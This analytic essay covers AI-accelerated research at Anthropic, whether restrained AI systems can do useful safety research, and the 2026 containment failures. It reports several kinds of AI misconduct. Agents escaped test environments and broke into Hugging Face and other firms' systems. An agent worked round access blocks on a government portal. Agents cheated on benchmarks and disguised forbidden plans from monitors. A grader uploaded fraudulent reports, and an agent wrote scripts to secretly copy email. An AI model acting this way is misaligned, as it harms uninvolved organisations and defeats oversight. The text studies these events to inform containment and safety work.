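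Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a factor of two or more plausible.

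METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

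The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still deny that the rate of AI progress had changed, apart from one step at Mythos. The case for acceleration is much stronger when METR includes models that Anthropic has trained but not released.

Anthropic has since changed its position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models. The August statement is therefore out of date, although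 the new one is partly a forecast.

### Whether the faster pace will last

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, and we simply add up the contributions, AI accounts for about 40% of current progress, which is still short of Bostrom's crossover. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarized METR's conclusions in a response that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

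Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Part of the progress comes from more computing power, so progress from better methods must be perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

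The same assumption explains why the process might stall. If labour becomes 100 times as productive while computing power for experiments stays fixed, work on methods goes only ten times as fast. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident it had found them all.

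If the pace did keep rising, there would be much less time. If the four-month doubling time describes the earlier rate and the pace has now doubled, systems would cross the illustrative range in about 11 months. That would fall to just under nine months if the pace doubled again over the following year.

All of this is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. Hanson had listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, so the secrecy could also help a single company pull ahead.

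The estimate also depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Before October 2025, Anthropic may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies'.

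Naam found slow growth in the length of real research tasks at OpenAI, but he used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hadn't published enough detail. His figures and METR's could therefore both be right. METR's estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks, whereas Naam was interested in messy ones.

AI agents working alone have done less well. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The two best models sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people need roughly $2,500 per percentage point, so they would have achieved about 4% with $10,000. Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than the ones METR tested, but most of their effect so far seems to come from helping people.

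### Overseers that improve too

The calculation so far applies to overseers whose capabilities stay fixed. People's capabilities mostly do, at least without better tools, so any progress by an AI widens the gap. But AI overseers can improve along with the systems they watch, and the gap then depends on how far the newest overseer that people can trust lags behind the newest system.

If the best systems gain *r* index points a year and the newest trusted overseer is *L* years behind, the gap is *r* × *L*. At 15 points a year and a lag of four months, the gap is 5 points. If the growth rate and the lag don't change, it stays at 5 points however capable the systems become. Restraints that could survive that gap might therefore keep working far above human level, if people can keep passing trust from one overseer to the next.

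Faster growth therefore widens the gap as well as shortening the time available. If growth doubles to 30 points a year and people still need four months to decide whether to trust a system, the gap doubles to 10 points. Someone who puts the failure threshold at 8 points would rely on restraints at the original rate but not at the doubled one. To keep the gap at 5 points, people would have to vet each overseer in two months. Rodriguez similarly argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when AI systems help build their successors and each new model arrives sooner, people have less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on the next.

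A four-month lag is probably optimistic. Carlsmith's example of an AI system that people could trust was GPT-4, from March 2023. GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch's index, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. If GPT-4 were still the newest trusted overseer, the gap would be about 41 points, eight times as large as with a four-month lag. People may have grounds to trust some later models, but an untrustworthy model would have good reason to behave well while people were deciding whether to trust it. Nobody knows how large a gap, in index points, a restraint can survive.

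### The first failure that nobody survives

Yudkowsky thinks the most dangerous step remains even if AI progress is gradual. In his view, people can survive an escape and learn from it while AI systems are weak. Once a system is capable enough that one escape could kill everyone, they must rely on lessons from when mistakes were survivable. In an online exchange with Shlegeris, he compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, he argued, the citizens can learn from it while it is young but can't rehearse with an adult that is able to burn the city down.

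As an illustration, he also supposed that two dozen things change between the survivable period and the one that follows. Twelve of the changes show up early in a milder form, and people imagine and test for another six, which leaves six surprises. He concluded that everyone dies if those surprises make a third of people's solutions fail.

This conclusion depends on how many of the solutions must work. If there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises, the chance of success is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, when safety requires all six, and about 99.9% when any one is enough. One participant in the discussion imagined a set of monitors, any of which could raise the alarm and get the AI shut down. Restraints are often layered this way, which favours the gradualists. But the monitors might share a weakness, and if the system learned to disguise its plans from all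 of them at once, six would be hardly better than one.

Shlegeris agreed that people couldn't avoid all risk at this step, but he saw no reason to think failure was likely. He pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain what about the situation would change, and he doubted that machine learning would produce so many abrupt changes at once.

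Shlegeris also distinguished the capability level at which AI systems start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. If the plotting starts much earlier, people can study it and test remedies while failures are still survivable. If it starts much later, people will have very capable systems that aren't plotting and can help. The danger is greatest if the two levels are close together. He acknowledged that very rapid progress would bring them close together in time, even if they are far apart in capability.

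Another participant was less hopeful about early experiments, because a capable AI may know whether it has a real opportunity. He compared this to a satellite that uses one set of software for tests and another for launch, where engineers could only ever run the satellite in test mode. Extra time would allow more experiments, but wouldn't make them more like a real opportunity.

Slow growth can make the jump in capability between systems smaller, though Yudkowsky is right that it can't remove the jump in what is at stake. If developers finish a new system every six weeks and capability grows 15 points a year, the last system whose escape people could survive is less than 2 points below the first one whose escape they couldn't. At ten times that rate, the difference is about 17 points. A restraint that held the earlier system is much more likely to hold the later one at the slower rate, but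 overseers would still be trusting the restraint with everyone's lives after testing it only on systems whose escape people could survive.

### Proposals to slow development

People can also try to gain time by slowing growth. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Slowing down makes systems take longer to cross the usable range, though it doesn't widen that range. If people's ability to vet AI overseers keeps improving in the meantime, slowing down also narrows the gap.

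Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation and described what Anthropic had done on its own. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would add about 6% to the 23 months in the example.

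Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to work on future models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The rate at which Anthropic trains models gives a rough estimate of how much such a wait would help. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which suggests one roughly every six weeks. If research stopped completely during the wait, a 14-day wait per model would lengthen the time in the range by a third, and a 90-day wait would roughly triple it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

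The rule would have more effect if AI systems began to build their successors within days. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations a year could help build the next, and with a 14-day wait, about 26. Neither wait limits how much capability increases between generations, so a developer could still make fewer, larger jumps, which are harder for restraints to withstand.

A company that slows down alone can't keep its lead for long. If it is three months ahead and halves its pace while a rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up in six months. After that, the rival determines how long the most capable systems stay in the range. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. A Freedom Bunker commentary points out that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes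 Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei's plan gives a regulator a kill switch without explaining who would control the regulator.

Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day rule, so a new model can help with that work immediately. Safety research can then speed up while other research waits, which is the main purpose of pacing. But people are then using the model while they are still finding out how far they can trust it, so the restraints have to hold from the first day.

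## How capable a restrained system must be to be worth having

Anthropic uses new models for safety research from the first day, which is worth the risk only if a model does that research well while restrained. Restraints may make it worse at this, since a measure that prevents harm may also prevent useful work. Yudkowsky thinks this conflict is so severe that no system can be both safe to contain and useful enough to matter.

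### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares set out the dilemma in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that developers could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete. That AI would be "safe but useless", because it couldn't cure a disease or invent anything. To get any benefit, people have to open a channel to the outside, and the AI can use the same channel to do harm.

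In their example, the AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, whose employers hope she will get miraculous new technology out of it. If nobody could have built the technology without the AI, Alice will almost certainly have to carry out steps she doesn't understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her. Unlike the AI-box role-plays, this argument doesn't depend on persuasion. Even if Alice were impossible to manipulate, she could still build something terrible by following the AI's instructions in good faith.

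The example is convincing for a superintelligence but less so for a system slightly more capable than Alice. If such a system suggests replacing a slow part of a program, she can read the new code and see what it does. The danger of a channel seems to depend mostly on how much of its output people can judge. A single "yes" could be disastrous if the question was whether to release a virus, while a 500-page formal proof is harmless to anyone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

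Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would accept the restrictions. Companies already connect their systems to the internet and to people's email because connected systems make more money. A restrained system could therefore be worth having for safety research but not worth selling.

### Weak systems and decisive acts

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, sets a much higher standard for usefulness. He assumes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that the leader's system has to perform a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building an AI that kills everybody. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks it only slightly overstates how much power such an act would take. A less capable system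 may be safe, but it wouldn't stop a rival six months behind from building a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky claims that no weak system could perform a pivotal act. He argues that if an act needed no more ability than people already have, only opposition from rivals of about the same ability would keep them from doing it now. They therefore need a system that can work out things they can't, which means they can't check its plan. He concludes that no output is both decisive and checkable by people. His main evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and haven't found one.

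By this standard the usable range is empty almost by definition, because a system becomes useful only when it does things its overseers can't follow. That conclusion is much weaker if a system can be useful by doing a lot of ordinary work. A thousand copies of a system as good and as fast as a skilled person, running day and night, would do as much as 4,200 people working 40 hours a week. They might repair flaws in the world's software that engineers could repair themselves if there were enough engineers. Christiano expects AI systems to help first in small ways, which fits this picture better than it fits a single decisive act. But rivals could use similar systems to speed up their own work, and somebody has to check what the thousand copies produce.

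### Whether checking is easier than producing

Mathematicians can spend years looking for a proof that others can read in a few weeks. If the proof is in a formal language, a simple program can check every step, so no one has to trust or understand whoever wrote it. Programs that come with tests are nearly as easy to check, although tests cover only the cases someone thought of.

Checking work isn't always easier than producing it. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Overseers can partly avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. They would lose some good programs, but they could trust the rest to stop. Restrained systems may be most useful where people can similarly accept work only in a form they can check.

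Nobody knows how to insist on that for a plan whose effects appear years later. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't tell by inspecting an AI's outputs whether the consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a real world that people understand only partly. He thinks people could foresee every effect of a plan, as with Deep Blue's moves, only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field.

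Christiano claims in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in virtually every field, checking research is much easier than doing it. This compares two kinds of effort, whereas Yudkowsky doubts that even a great effort at checking would be enough, so the two views don't directly contradict each other. Wentworth guesses in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Christiano has a somewhat stronger underlying intuition, which is that checking is generally easy. A commenter on that post objects that this is a completely different claim. Wentworth argues in the same discussion that people can't hand over alignment if their survival depends on even one property they can't easily verify.

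Reviewing proposals can be far easier than finding a solution and still be too unreliable to depend on, especially when good work is rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals for aligning a stronger system, and 10 of them would work. If reviewers approve nine of those 10 and 5% of the other 990, they approve about 50 proposals that won't work, and only about 15% of the approved proposals would work. If they wrongly approved only one bad proposal in 1,000, the share would be about 90%, and they could rely on what they approved.

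### Safety research that looks right and isn't

Wentworth argued in 2025 that early, roughly human-level systems are most likely to fail by producing research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong, rather than by escaping or deliberately sabotaging the work. In this scenario, a company asks such a system how to align a superintelligence. The researchers can't test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a mistake could kill everyone. They believe they have solved the problem, and the company goes ahead with building one.

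Evidence that the system isn't plotting against anyone wouldn't show that its proposal is right, since an honest system can be wrong. Asking it to criticise its own proposal might not help either. Wentworth thinks it is much easier to find an argument that satisfies a particular group of researchers than to find a real solution. He doesn't think more intermediate generations of AI would change this, because each would have to get the next to solve the problem properly.

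If Wentworth is right, a system needs less capability to write convincing safety research than to write correct safety research. A system between those two levels could stay within every restraint and still cause a disaster through its advice. To use a system safely, people would have to know whether it had reached the higher level, and they would be judging that from the research it wrote.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examines a similar problem in more detail. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as judging what a test on today's systems implies about a much stronger system.

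Even if every test result is correct, combining the results can make developers far too confident that a system is safe. Suppose they start with even odds that a new system is safe, and run five tests that a safe system is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If the system passes all five and the tests are independent, the odds that it is safe are 100,000 to 1. But if the tests share an assumption that makes them equivalent to a single test, the odds are only 10 to 1, which leaves about a 9% chance that the system is dangerous.

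People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI's errors may also be unlike a person's, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Other sciences correct such errors over time. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. In alignment, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

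### Automated researchers on problems with a score

The best evidence that restrained systems can already help with safety comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the model's scores on several benchmarks, and tried again.

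The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for flattery and the highest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Choosing the best of about 150 attempts makes a result look better than it is, because some attempts score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark hidden for each behaviour. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if each score was as likely to fall as to rise.

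The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose an idea. Claude's best method beat theirs on all seven behaviours they tackled, and Claude passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The scoring also put first attempts at a heavy disadvantage, because it used a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The result is most fairly read as showing that a system that can easily try 150 ideas beats a person who gets one try.

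The copies of Claude worked under real restraints. A monitor read their code before it ran, the operating system blocked access to the hidden data, and they couldn't train their models on a stronger model's answers. In a trial on flattery, Chen and colleagues cut off internet access and detected no loss of performance, although the copies could still read a survey of published methods. The researchers ran each version of that trial only once, but the result is some evidence against the claim that restraints make a system useless, since closing one of the most dangerous channels seems to have reduced performance very little.

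The monitoring was less reassuring. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan so the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. But both monitors were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the oversight was untrusted by Carlsmith's definition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

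They also had a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what safety researchers would eventually need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. The capability gap was tiny, at 156 to 158 on the Epoch index. In about 60 hours Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet was optimizing for the same automated audit that measured its success, so the real difference may be larger than these figures suggest.

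All these results come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, which the paper says is 100 to 1,000 times fewer than published training methods for open models use. Anthropic's announcement calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure. Outsiders can't check that comparison, but they can check much of the rest because the code and benchmarks for the main experiments are public.

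People can check here whether a score went up, but they had to judge for themselves whether the benchmarks measure what matters in a powerful system, and they did so when they chose the benchmarks. This is one of the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues say much the same, and warn that their results may not carry over to research without a score.

### Automated researchers on open questions

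Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model on research of that kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented chips to answer each question and write a paper. People who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

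They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak tests and didn't start again when the remaining idea failed. The agent working on the second question tried a few signals from inside the model and found none that worked. It then concluded that no such signal could help, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called "a huge leap".

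Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. In one run, the agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same faults, though that model spent its whole budget too quickly, in just over two days.

The study also bears on the dispute over checking. The agents had AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, so they could recognise bad research much better than produce good research, as Christiano would expect. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

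The results are harder to reconcile with Wentworth's worry, because the bad research didn't fool the graders. But they had spent months on the same questions, and nobody has that advantage when judging a proposal for aligning a superintelligence. One of the outside AI review tools, a less expert judge, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. The papers were also so badly written that readers had reason to be suspicious. A later model that writes clearly but reasons no better would test Wentworth's argument more seriously.

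Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders were co-authors of the study who knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. That team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, whose case for diminishing returns depends partly on such doubts. However, the researchers extended the agents' deadline and added instructions to correct faults they had seen in trial runs, and the agents still failed.

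The companies' own claims about open-ended research are much harder to assess. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success in "open-ended" coding sessions, but a language model judged whether those sessions succeeded. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks.

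### Which tasks are above the threshold

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were probably capable enough to be worth having for safety work that can be scored reliably. They could find good fixes for known failures quickly and cheaply, under restraints that didn't seem to slow them much. The evidence is mostly Anthropic's, but others can repeat this kind of work. Systems were probably also capable enough for the engineering behind research, and the evidence for that comes from people who had no obvious wish to find it. Some systems therefore fall within Carlsmith's sweet spot, if saving safety researchers a lot of labour counts as radical help.

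The systems that Kirgis and colleagues tested were below the threshold for choosing a research direction and recognising when a question remains unanswered. Stronger models existed by the autumn, so the result may already be out of date. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Fable 5, which they left out of the first study because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

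No system has come near the decisive act that *AGI Ruin* calls for, and results like Chen and colleagues' can't show that one is unnecessary. The need for one depends on whether checkable work can add up to a way of aligning much stronger systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests having automated researchers work on the methods people use to evaluate alignment research. If that succeeded, people could check more of what later systems produce, and useful work could go beyond what today's benchmarks cover. But somebody would have to judge whether the new evaluation methods were any good, and Wentworth and Bowkis both give reasons to think people could get that wrong without noticing.

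Chen and colleagues also worry that safety research will improve more slowly than the systems it is meant to make safe. They could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But they expect some failures to appear only after a system has been working for days, and testing for those will take far longer. Capability research usually gets quicker feedback. A restrained system could therefore be useful by any ordinary standard and still not help safety research enough for it to keep up.

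## What the containment failures of 2026 show

Claude Opus 4.8 did useful safety research under restraints that mostly held. But in 2026, other leading systems got into computers belonging to people uninvolved in the tests.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. It disclosed this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Google's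 Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. Google heard about it from the testing firm in late July and confirmed it in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI noticed in August and told the agency in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

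None of these systems was vastly superhuman overall. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol an open research question, it made many of the same mistakes as Opus 4.8.

Pessimists can take these failures as a sign that restraints fail even earlier than Yudkowsky supposed. People who trust well-built restraints can blame careless construction. Gradualists can point out that everyone survived and that the companies made repairs. How well each reading fits depends on why the restraints failed.

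### Open connections, slow alarms and skill

Anthropic's three cases are very weak evidence about the capability gap at which restraints fail, because the models weren't trying to defeat any restraint. The company had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. The models then used basic techniques to enter the organisations' systems.

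Google's case had the same cause. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular called Google's incident the same problem that had affected other companies, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular's tests. One mistake therefore probably explains incidents at four companies, and counting them as four separate failures would exaggerate how often restraints fail.

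The Medicare agent defeated a restraint by getting round repeated blocks, but the blocks belonged to the Australian government and protected a public site with non-sensitive data. OpenAI itself failed mainly at detection. It took at least six weeks to notice, then waited until 10 September to email the agency. It told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*).

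Only the Hugging Face case clearly required exceptional skill. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The agents were therefore better at finding security flaws than the people who had checked the environment, even though they may have been worse than people at choosing a research direction.

The agents also had plenty of time. According to OpenAI, they first reached the internet on 26 May, and one of its teams noticed some of this activity within days. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise how serious it was. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access and eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed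 in November, alleges instead that, by OpenAI's own admission, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, people hadn't foreseen the agents' strategy but could have recognised it in progress, and by Carlsmith's standard the system hadn't yet reached the failure threshold. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying this incident, so it isn't surprising that they recognise it. The monitors also read the agents' written reasoning, in which some agents openly discussed whether the attack was allowed. The monitors might do much worse against a model like Astra, which can keep some incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning when told to avoid detection.

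### Whether restraints failed earlier than the doctrine supposed

Yudkowsky doubted that even a locked basement would hold an unfriendly AI above human level. The systems involved in the containment failures of 2026 were uneven in ability and far from superintelligent, so a pessimist could argue that he had overestimated restraints.

That argument relies on the systems' average ability, but the relevant gap was in computer security. The agents also worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep agents with separate tasks apart, but it describes how they shared discoveries and divided up the work. They resembled the committee of copies that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had warned about. The group was badly coordinated, and its members sometimes got in each other's way, but it was still a much stronger opponent than the lone agents OpenAI had planned for. The restraint therefore failed against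 a group with a large lead in computer security, as the doctrine would predict.

The incidents more strongly support the other part of the doctrine, that safety has to come from an AI's goals. OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, an earlier post about the company's models, Zvi Mowshowitz called restraints "a fine defense-in-depth strategy" but was more worried about models that get around their instructions to finish a task.

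In several cases, the models' own behaviour limited the harm after the restraints failed. Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised it was in a real company's system. The newest of the three Claude models also stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack.

But this behaviour was no more reliable than the restraints. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three models that faced different situations. Refusals also help less when there are many agents. If each of 500 agents had a 95% chance of refusing to take part in an attack, about 25 would join in, and that might be enough to carry it out.

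### Whether careless building explains the failures

There is a lot of evidence of carelessness. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards on its public products and without the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, though no court has yet tested its claims. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have checked every connection before the tests and watched the logs during them.

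OpenAI later tested how much its ordinary precautions would have helped. With the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But companies run so many tests that serious incidents could still happen. If the precautions cut the rate of serious incidents from 1% of runs to 0.01%, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent runs would fall from near certainty to about 10%. In 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed, there would still be about 14 incidents on average.

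Investigators can also easily call a restraint careless after it has failed, because they know which flaw to look for. OpenAI had tested its environment and thought it was sound. If every restraint that fails counts as careless, then by definition careful ones never fail, and the claim that careful restraints hold can't help anyone decide which to trust. People would have to agree on what counts as careful before the test.

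Some of the carelessness may be hard to avoid. Developers remove the usual safeguards when testing new models to learn what the models can do without them. *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that developers also have to build the container before they know how capable the system is. A new system's restraints may therefore be weakest when its overseers know least about it.

Carelessness probably explains the incidents at Anthropic and Google, and at least half of what happened at OpenAI. A more careful company could therefore contain a larger capability gap than these cases suggest. But the incidents are much better evidence of what companies actually contain than of what they could contain if they did everything right, a distinction Wentworth drew. These companies are among the richest and most experienced in the field.

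### Whether people learned from survivable failures

None of the four cases was a catastrophe, but they led to changes. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It also paused its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic also paused training.

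OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic found its own failure in a review it began because of OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it was initially able to reach hadn't noticed anything. This is roughly what gradualists would expect.

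The repairs had mixed results. After the incident on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that the agents had misused. By its own timeline, it finished on 8 July, and the agents were back on the internet the same day. The repairs in August went much further, and the known incidents since then seem milder. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 6 October an AI model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. In a case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

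Most of the 19 incidents that OpenAI had listed by mid-October happened in May or June. This is only weak evidence that the repairs worked, though they may have, because OpenAI took months to discover or disclose most of the incidents. Its October list would probably include few from August and September even if nothing had improved.

Slow detection also makes the lessons less useful. Anthropic found its earliest case 12 to 16 weeks after it happened. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, the length of task the best systems can complete roughly doubles in that period. The company was therefore learning how its restraints had performed against outdated systems.

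Other developers can't learn from failures they don't hear about. Google thought its case didn't need public disclosure because it had caused no harm. According to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026), it was Reuters that revealed OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum.

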